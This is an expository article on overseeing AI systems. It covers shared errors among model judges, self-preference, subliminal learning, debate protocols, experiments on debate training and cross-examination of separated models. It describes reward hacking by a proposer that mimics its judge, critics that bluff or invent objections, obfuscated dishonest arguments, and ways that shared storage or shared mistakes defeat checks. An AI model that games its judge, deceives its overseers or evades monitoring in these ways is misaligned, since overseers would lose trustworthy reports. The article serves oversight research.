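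The test misses consistent errors. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, and the test detects the contradiction. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, they have made what Gorbett and colleagues call a *shared flip*. They have the facts backwards, but their verdicts look just like those of two models that have them right. The test therefore proves only that the false agreement rate is at least 6%, when the real rate is 10%.

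More unlabelled data can't close that gap. If two models both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are both right if "larger" is true and both wrong if it is false, but their verdicts don't show which. The test is also weakest on the checkers a developer would most want, because training a model to answer opposites consistently removes its contradictions and leaves errors that are nearly all flips, where the model gets both opposites wrong.

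Gorbett and colleagues tried the test on 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They come from five families, range from GPT-J (2021) to Gemma 4, and have between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The full study used five datasets, covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences between sentences, and the sentiment of film reviews. The misconceptions dataset has no true opposites, so the complement test covers only the other four.

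They read each model's verdict both from its output and with *probes*. The output was the probability the model gave to answering "yes" when asked whether the claim was true. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. They built a mass-mean probe, which uses the difference between the average activity on true claims and on false ones, and a logistic probe, which fits a logistic regression to the same data.

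The models' outputs leaned heavily towards "yes", which produces many contradictions and makes the test look better than it is. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the test proved 30% to 78% of the outputs' false agreements, depending on the dataset. For probes the range was 5% to 77%. The worst case was mass-mean probes on questions about a passage, where 73% of false agreements were shared flips.

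They also calculated how much of what two models both accept is false. For the outputs of a typical pair, with the same correction, the false share was 8% to 37% on the three harder datasets, where 2% to 11% could be proved false from contradictions alone. On simple facts, the false share was under 3%. So agreement between two models can be much weaker evidence of correctness on some kinds of work than on others.

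The study also tested the common advice to choose a checker from a different model family. The table gives the results for probes.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. About half of false agreement is the overlap that two fallible checkers would have by chance, and changing the family does not reduce that half. False agreement rose slightly for logistic probes because two of the five families contain only one model each, and those two models are less accurate than average and can appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement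 for logistic probes is 8.4% both within and across families. For mass-mean probes, the gain of about one point remains, but it is no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by looking up who made the models. Kohli's results also support this, since the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike.

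Two features of the study limit how far these rates apply to real checking. The models gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and they judged ready-made claims instead of another model's work. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may overlap more when one model reviews another's writing.

### Why the mistakes overlap

Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, that some items are hard for everyone, certainly accounts for part of the overlap, and it applies to people too. Kohli estimated the number of effective votes in a human panel by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the 100 available. Ten people came to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. Because each draw is independent, the whole shortfall from ten must come from differences between items. These figures imply that people's errors are also correlated, but only at 0.08 to 0.16, well below the correlation for the models.

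Kohli also tested how much of the models' shared error comes from some items being harder than others. If the nine models had made errors at the same rates but independently, their majority vote would have been about 94% accurate on the main task, compared with the 72% that the panel achieved. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained only 7% of that gap, or about 14% on a finer scale. Difficulty could still explain more of it, because some items may be easy for people but hard for every model.

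If models do make the same mistakes, it may be because they learned from much the same text. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Spiro compared the models' forecasting biases on five topics with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few of those forecasters could have been copying a chatbot. The two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models picked up theirs from human writing. But a correlation across five topics is weak evidence, and this one narrowly missed statistical significance. A better experiment would train similar models on separate bodies of text and compare their mistakes, which none of these studies did.

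The reason models miss the same item affects which checker to choose. If the item is hard for any reader, a human reviewer will probably miss it too. If models miss it only because of how they learned, a person or a conventional program might catch it easily. The models' verdicts don't show which explanation is correct, because many models would fail on the same items in either case.

There is better evidence that common lineage matters, although the effect is usually modest. On the larger of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, two models with the same base architecture agreed on their errors 7.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and two from the same company 6.6 points more often. On the other leaderboard, a common company added only 2.2 points. The errors of Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched unusually closely. Both models missed about 22% of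 the questions, and on those they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two, but such a close match is hard to explain without a common origin.

Models can also become alike through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. When they asked the second copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Models passed on harmful tendencies in a similar way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with obvious bad associations.

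The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different bases. Cloud and colleagues helped explain why by proving that, if two models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the first model's outputs can't move the second away from the first, whatever those outputs are about. A developer who distils a checker from the model it will check can't rely on reading the training data to find out what the checker has inherited. However, the experiments tested preferences and conduct, not whether a checker also inherits blind spots.

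*Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, is another possible cause of false approvals. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare news summaries. The models picked out their own summaries more often than chance and tended to score them higher. Further training that made a model better at recognising its own text also increased its preference for that text. This is fairly good evidence that recognition contributes to the bias, at least for models of that generation.

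Some of what looks like favouritism is shared error. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as an answer key to mark the others. Each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most for models from the same company. This happened because a wrong answer was marked right when the model used as the key had given the same wrong answer. Style can't have played any part, because the marking didn't take into account who had answered or how they had phrased it. Hiding a model's identity from its judge, or paraphrasing its work, might reduce self-preference but wouldn't reduce shared error.

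### When another model still helps

A panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than its best member. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (*SynthAVE*, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each, or 21 configurations, to check labels on 12,726 product listings. Each configuration judged whether a listing's text supported a stated fact, such as the colour of a laptop stand. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, not much more than Kohli's. But the majority vote was right about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

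That comparison favours the panel, because the panel helped to decide what counted as right. For 88.9% of listings, the panel's majority agreed with the data generator's label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review. A judge that correctly dissented in those cases was therefore marked wrong. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 3%, which implies that about 2% of all the reference labels were wrong in the panel's favour. Correcting for this would leave the panel about 3 points ahead if the best judge had made all the same mistakes, or about 1 point behind if it had made none of them. The panel is probably still ahead, since a good judge will usually side with the majority, but its lead may be smaller than reported.

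The study also gives some support to using different models. Panels of three judges were right 91.8% of the time on average when each judge was a different model, against 89.9% when one model was given three differently worded prompts. This doesn't contradict Gorbett and colleagues' result about families, because rewording the prompt for one model is a much easier alternative to beat than adding another model from the same family. A panel also has a practical advantage, since nobody needs to know in advance which judge is best. Kohli's best judge clearly beat the majority on two of three tasks, but identifying that judge required labelled data.

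A second checker's accuracy often matters more than how much its errors differ from the first's. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. The share of false claims that both accept is then 9.8%. Replacing the second checker with an equally accurate one whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the first's would lower that share to 8.2%. Replacing it with one that accepts 10% of false claims, at the original correlation, would lower it to 6.3%. More accurate models tend to share more of their errors, but even if the correlation rose to 0.5, the share would be 8.0%, slightly lower than with the less correlated checker.

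Gorbett and colleagues compared models' outputs with mass-mean probes, matching how often each method answered "true". False agreement fell from 13.3% with outputs to 9.1% with probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater accuracy, and the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs'. They also trained a detector to find false agreements from the internal activity of both models. Given one false agreement and one correct one, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time, but only about 65% of the time on unfamiliar datasets. Ordinary logistic probes, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, did so 90% of the time on familiar data.

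Accuracy is a less reliable guide to choosing a whole panel. Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 judges, on four datasets. In all eight cases, they could improve the panel of the most accurate models by replacing two members with models that ranked 15th or lower on their own. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their judges disagreed with human opinion in more varied ways. The panels probably improved because the top models were repeating one another's mistakes, while the weaker ones made different mistakes that the others could outvote. Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains on new work would probably be smaller.

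## Debate between opposed models

Debate sets two models against each other and rewards the winner, so each gains by finding the other's mistakes, unlike the judges on a panel. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge unaided.

In the simplest version, two models see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a judge picks the one that said the most useful true things. The game is *zero-sum*, so whatever one model gains, the other loses. Training repeats the game many times, usually with one model playing both sides, and reinforces whatever wins. After that, the model can answer questions without holding a debate each time.

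Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. One model answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather, although a full comparison would cover both. If each model raises the objection most likely to win, the points they leave out probably wouldn't have changed the result, so a short debate can replace a very long one.

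The case for expecting honesty is that a model that gives a false answer loses to any opponent that can find the lie and explain it to the judge. Irving and colleagues therefore hope that both models will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's *Nash equilibria*, the pairs of strategies where neither model can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Neither has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer. The argument depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a hypothesis to test. It could fail if the judge already believes the lie. Rewarding both models for seeming honest wouldn't help, because the developer has no separate measure of honesty and the models could agree on the same lies.

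In a debate, the *proposer* is the model whose answer is in question, and the *critic* is its opponent. In ordinary review, an objection is informative because a reviewer doesn't object to everything. A critic rewarded for winning has an incentive to attack good answers too, so the useful evidence is whether its objection convinces the judge. A bad answer is rejected only if the critic finds the flaw and the judge recognises it. If the critic finds 80% of flaws and the judge upholds 90% of those objections, 28% of bad answers are still accepted.

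In Irving and colleagues' experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two programs took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the second program didn't have to name its false digit in advance, because it could then switch to a different false digit that fit the pixels already revealed.

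### One disputed number in 1,024

Adding up a list of numbers is a simple example of how a debate narrows to something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues use a similar example about counting prime numbers. Suppose a proposer claims that 1,024 invoices total $500,900, when the true total is $500,000, and the judge has no time to add them up.

The critic disputes the total, so the proposer must give a subtotal for each half of the pile. The two subtotals have to add up to $500,900, which the judge can check. The true subtotals are $260,000 and $240,000, so the proposer has to misstate at least one. It gives $260,900 and $240,000. The critic, which has also added up the invoices, disputes the first half, and the proposer must split those 512 invoices into two groups of 256. Each round halves the number of invoices in dispute. After ten rounds the proposer is defending a single invoice,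 which it says is for $1,150. The judge looks at the invoice and sees that it is for $250.

The judge has done ten short additions and read one invoice. Spreading the error over several invoices would only give the critic more places to object. If the total had been right, the proposer could have given correct subtotals throughout, and the critic would have ended up disputing an invoice that the judge could see was correct. Checking about a million invoices would take only ten more rounds.

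Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can only make quick checks could use a debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems that would take an astronomical amount of time to solve directly. If a single model presented its solution instead, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check. The result for debate assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

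In each round of the invoice example, the critic has to know which half is wrong. Suppose both models misread the same smudged invoice as $1,150. The critic's own total also comes to $500,900, so it has no reason to dispute the claim. If it objected anyway and chose a half at random each time, it would reach the bad invoice once in 1,024 debates. Shared mistakes are a particular concern because Irving and colleagues want evenly matched debaters. The easiest way to get them is to use copies of one model, which are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

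### When both models know there is a flaw

Debate can also fail when the critic knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that in debates between people about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The paper calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

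Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty of finding them. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of those statements is false, but identifying the false one round after round would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can also claim that some step in the honest side's proof must be wrong although nobody can say which, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

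Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats. The result is either a defence of something true or a set of plausible but false assumptions that together support a false conclusion.

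Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. In one about physics, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a single step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable. They concluded that debate can be trusted only where a random check would find a flaw in a wrong argument, either because the argument is short or because it is robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong.

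### Protocols that limit the problem

The first reply was *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), in which the proposer writes out every step of the argument in a form that a person could check. The critic points to a bad step, and the judge checks only that one. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than it takes to work through the argument once, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

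Some steps are matters of opinion. In one example, the proposer reviews research on caffeine and learning, leaves out a study that it considers flawed, and estimates a 75% chance that a person would agree. If the critic disputes this estimate, the judge asks several people, and the proposer wins if close to 75% of them agree. This version works efficiently only if small errors in such probabilities have little effect on the final answer.

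The protocol also assumes that models can predict human judgements very accurately and that the proposer can write out the full argument. The second assumption may be harder to meet. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that people can check may be far too long to produce, even if the model's own version is short. For everyday use after training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debate without people and trusting the proposer's output unless the critic objects. The assurance would then depend entirely on how well the critic can find real flaws.

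*Prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025) avoids writing everything out. The proposer breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the critic estimates the probability that each is true. The proposer then picks one and says whether the critic's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge. The proposer's reward depends on how wrong the critic's probabilities were, and it gains only if it gets the direction of the error right.

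This makes the proposer responsible for finding an error. Suppose it splits a false claim into ten smaller ones. One of them is false, but neither model knows which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the proposer picks is probably true, so the critic is off by only ten percentage points. If the proposer splits that smaller claim in the same way, the critic's next error is about one point. The proposer therefore earns very little, even though neither model has found the flaw.

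A critic can use the same doubts against a correct argument, so an honest proposer needs an argument that can withstand them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this property, *stability*, with a number ρ. If the answer to each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. In their example, two-thirds of published studies support a drug. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. An argument with 99 steps that fails if any one of them is wrong has a ρ of 99.

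The protocol therefore rejects some true claims that have only fragile arguments behind them. It also assumes that an honest proposer can answer every smaller claim. The critic may need more computing power than the proposer, and the amount it needs rises exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each step, so each step can have only a few. Even then, the guarantee against dishonest proposers holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Three of the authors also found an error in the main theorem, caused by the original definition of stability, and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

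*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that gives a guarantee for each question. The proposer again breaks its claim into smaller ones and commits to an answer for each. The critic can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. Otherwise, it picks one answer at random, with probabilities that depend on how the answers combine, and the debate continues from there. The critic doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

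In the drug example, if the proposer counts two-thirds of the studies as supporting the drug when most do not, at least a quarter of the studies it counts as supportive are not, so a random choice among them has at least a one-in-four chance of landing on a false answer. With three such levels, a single debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of reaching a false statement, and about 293 debates would catch the lie with 99% probability. If there were 99 studies or smaller claims at each level, checking everything would mean looking at 970,299 items.

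In the invoice example, the protocol saves no work over reading every invoice. An exact total is wrong if either half is wrong, so ρ is 2 in each of the ten rounds, and the chance of finding a single bad invoice at random is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

Li and colleagues prove that in their protocol each debater's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the critic's winning strategy depends on the proposer's. Their protocol covers the same stable problems and also requires that the honest proposer be able to answer the smaller claims. It is *instance-optimal*, meaning that no other protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers could do substantially better on a given breakdown of a problem.

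These protocols make Barnes and Christiano's informal conclusion about robust arguments precise, but they don't make fragile arguments easy to check, and a lot of important work is fragile, such as a program that one wrong line can break. They also rely on the judge being right about the small question at the end, so a debate that ends at the smudged invoice doesn't help if a person would misread it too.

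### What happens with real judges

Early experiments gave mixed results, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could see evidence that the judges couldn't. That same year, Kenton and colleagues found weaker and less consistent benefits when the judges could see all the evidence.

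Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all fully visible. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, a second instance of that model acted as a critic that was free to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline was *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues without a critic. The table shows how adding the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last column gives the share of the correct verdicts reviewed by the researchers in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

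| Debater / judge | Task | Change in judge's score | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

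The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero.

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the two that didn't, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Each pair had either both a better critic and a judge that tested its claims, or neither, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough alone. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

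In the three successful pairs, judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters most for an approval. Their acceptance rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rate of rejecting right ones barely changed. After hearing the critic, the judges scored within three points of the critic itself. This suggests that they learned roughly what the critic knew and little more. When the critic was wrong, it had usually endorsed a wrong answer, so the judge heard no objection to the errors the critic shared with the proposer.

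In the successful pairs, argument after the opening statements rarely changed the verdict. Judges who read only those statements agreed with judges who read a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For labelling answers, one independent critique seems about as useful as a longer exchange and takes less computation.

People may benefit more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate, and about half of them began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard a single advocate, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

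The improvement is better established than the final level of 57.6%, which, with only 92 people, isn't clearly better than guessing between two statements. Another group, which read a debate before discussing it, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%, but that change wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Most of the AI judges didn't improve. Of five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate, going from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this may have been due to chance. Three small open models all became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed the commercial models to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Two of the five then improved significantly, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%.

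These results don't show that people are better judges than models in general. Without implanted beliefs, the commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could correct fewer of their answers and mislead them on more. Carro and colleagues also assigned the sides, so every judge heard a capable model defend the false statement, whereas the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could agree with a correct answer.

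### Training models to debate

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, and its effect on a single verdict may differ from its effect over thousands of training rounds. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the model playing both proposer and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. It voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the remaining share.

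The baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the same judge rewarded the proposer with no critic involved. Neither method used the correct answers during training, but Kenton and colleagues used them afterwards to measure what the model had learned.

Without a critic, the proposer soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (*reward hacking*), and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments made to look like the judge's. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and did not decline afterward. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

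The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points because, without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Critics learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 150 words, which also limits how well a critic can explain a subtle error. They think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such limits. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which used a less capable model and easier problems. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

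Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, even when its instructions were to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The difficulty there was apparently in getting the judge to accept what the critic knew.

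Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, making up quotations from the proposer's solution. Letting the proposer reply made the weakened judge more reliable and raised its accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge without a reply. Replies had made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues' finding is compatible with this, because they measured single verdicts and not the effects of training, and the judges that benefited in their study could check claims themselves.

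Another set of trials tested models told to misbehave. A proposer told to give wrong answers started with much lower accuracy but recovered to about the same peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues then also told the critic to persuade the judge that wrong solutions were right and right ones wrong. They tried this only with the weakened judge and a proposer that was also told to mislead.

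Accuracy still peaked at about the same level as in debates without these instructions, but the judge's verdicts were worse. Training didn't stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors. This may be because a critic loses reward when it praises a wrong solution but gains reward when the judge believes a false objection to a right one. Kenton and colleagues describe the test as relatively mild, since a misleading instruction is probably easier to train away than a tendency the model has already learned.

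Invented objections are a problem even when the verdict is correct, because a judge may reject a faulty solution for the wrong reason. Most studies would not detect this. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have mainly measured whether judges reach the right verdict and have paid much less attention to whether they find the actual error. Its datasets include experts' descriptions of the errors, so they can be used to test both. Some of the items are arguments that correctly call a program faulty but misidentify the fault.

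### Discussion that aims at agreement

"Multi-agent debate" often refers to a different method. In the version Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. There is no judge to persuade, and no model is rewarded for exposing another's mistake. A majority vote can settle the final answer, so any improvement could come from the discussion or from the vote alone.

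Carro and colleagues compared discussion with voting among judges who had already read a debate between two opposed models. Human judges were about as accurate after discussion (62.2%) as before it (63.0%). Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 53.8% of the time when they took a simple majority vote, but only 44.0% of the time when they had to discuss the question until they agreed. The panels' scores are low because the researchers gave some copies true beliefs about the topic and others false ones. The judges were also assessing somebody else's debate instead of solving a problem together, so these results are only indirect evidence about Du and colleagues' method.

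Judges that were copies of one model tended to side with the majority, whether or not it was right. When agreement was optional, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and those in the majority 8% of the time. A lone judge with the right answer gave it up in 26% of cases, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it in 18%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% among seven judges drawn from five models, whereas seven copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

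When models agree after a discussion, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had not seen one another's answers, because some may only have followed the majority. A developer who wants to know how much support an answer has should record each model's answer before the discussion begins.

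## Cross-examination of separated models

Police question two suspects in separate rooms because a false alibi is harder to keep consistent when neither suspect can hear the other. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) formalizes this idea with two *provers* who try to convince a *verifier* that a claim is true. The provers have unlimited computing power and may be dishonest, while the verifier can only make quick checks. The provers can agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questioning starts, neither can send the other a message or see the other's questions.

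The model allows for provers who, like Ben-Or and colleagues' suspects, have "worked long and hard to prepare a joint alibi". A test has *soundness* if a false claim will probably fail it whatever the provers agreed in advance. Debate relies on one AI model opposing the other, but here both provers may argue for the false claim. The verifier relies on the provers being unable to communicate during the questioning, and on neither being able to predict what the verifier will ask the other.

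### Four points and three colours

Suppose two provers claim they can colour four points with three colours so that no two connected points match. Every point is connected to every other, so the claim is false. In each round, the verifier flips a coin. On heads, it picks a point at random and asks both provers for its colour, and the answers must match. On tails, it picks one of the six connections at random and asks each prover for the colour of a different end, and the answers must differ. *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (2019) describes a test of this kind, which it credits to Cleve and colleagues.

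A prover asked about point 2 can't tell whether the other prover was asked about the same point, so that their colours must match, or about a different point, so that they must differ. No strategy beats deciding beforehand which colour each prover will give for each point.

If the provers choose identical lists of colours, at least two of the four points share a colour. The connection between those points comes up in one in six tails rounds, so the verifier catches the provers with probability at least 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. If their lists differ at some point, that point comes up in one in four heads rounds, so the probability is at least 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Choosing lists at random doesn't help, because every pair of lists fails at least 1/12 of the time. The provers therefore pass all 60 rounds with probability at most (11/12)⁶⁰, or about 0.5%.

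If one of the six connections were missing, the claim would be true, because the two unconnected points could share a colour. Honest provers who had agreed on such a colouring would pass every round.

The test fails if either condition is missing. A single prover who had to colour both ends of a connection could say "red" and "blue" every time without having any colouring, and two provers who can talk could do the same. If the verifier alternated between the two tests, the provers would know when their answers should match and when they should differ.

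### What a second prover adds

One prover is enough for a colouring, because it could write the whole colouring down. A second prover matters when the full list of answers would be too long to write or read. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991) that two separated provers can convince a quick verifier of any true claim in NEXP, a class of problems where the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long. A single prover can do this only for PSPACE, the same class that Irving and colleagues obtained for debate. Ben-Or and colleagues had already shown that a third prover adds nothing further.

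Babai and colleagues trace the difference to whether the answers are fixed in advance. A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions so far. With two provers, the verifier can question the first at length, then pick one of those questions at random and put it to the second, which hasn't seen the others. If the first prover adapted its answers, at least one will differ from the answer the second would give. With 100 questions, the spot check finds such a discrepancy at least 1% of the time, so the verifier repeats the whole procedure with new random questions. The provers can talk between repetitions, because that doesn't help them predict the next questions.

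Even when the provers' answers are fixed, the verifier can miss a rare mistake. In the colouring test, a network with a million connections might have only one that breaks the rule, and the verifier would find it about once in two million rounds. Babai and colleagues avoid this by having the provers answer from a table of values of a polynomial, a formula that uses only addition and multiplication. Two different polynomials with small enough powers have different values at almost every point, so provers making a false claim have to give wrong values throughout the table, and the verifier will find them with a few random questions.

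### Questioning an earlier copy

Keeping human or mechanical provers apart takes some effort. *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020) describes a version of the colouring test with two verifiers, each next to one prover. The pairs are far enough apart, and the questions close enough together in time, that a signal travelling at the speed of light could not pass between the provers before they answer.

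A developer can easily separate AI models by saving a model's state, asking it a question, and restoring the saved state before asking another. The restored model won't remember the first question. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove that a verifier who can do this can check the same claims as one with separated provers. The guarantee fails if the model can use storage that the developer doesn't also restore. For example, an agent that can leave notes in a shared folder isn't separated from its own copies.

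Barnes and Christiano added this kind of cross-examination to debate in 2020, after finding that dishonest debaters often escaped by shifting the meaning of a word. Suppose a debater claims there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If its opponent disputes the first count, it lists 2, 3 and 5, and if its opponent disputes the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each list sounds reasonable, but together they count 5 twice.

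Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, the opponent can ask a copy of the debater, taken from before the dispute, whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers no, the second count is wrong. If it answers yes, the opponent can point out that the two ranges overlap, so the counts don't add up to a total. The copy can't choose the definition that helps the debater because, like the prover who hears "point 2", it has no information about which answer will be needed.

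In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, but the evidence from practice is thinner. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the debaters in Barnes and Christiano's experiments imitated cross-examination by going back to an earlier point, committing to a definition and replaying the debate from there, which depended on good faith. Barnes and Christiano thought this helped in several cases but didn't measure by how much. They also worried that a debater might stay too vague to contradict itself. Cross-examination doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem.

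The debater's opponent still has to be honest and ask the right question. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi look for proofs that don't need an honest model at all. The classical results don't carry over directly because they translate every step of a computation into algebra, which nobody can do when the step is asking a person's opinion or looking something up in an outside database. Earlier work had shown that no efficient check works for every computation with such steps, so the paper covers only *robust* ones, whose result stays the same even if a small share of those opinions or lookups are wrong.

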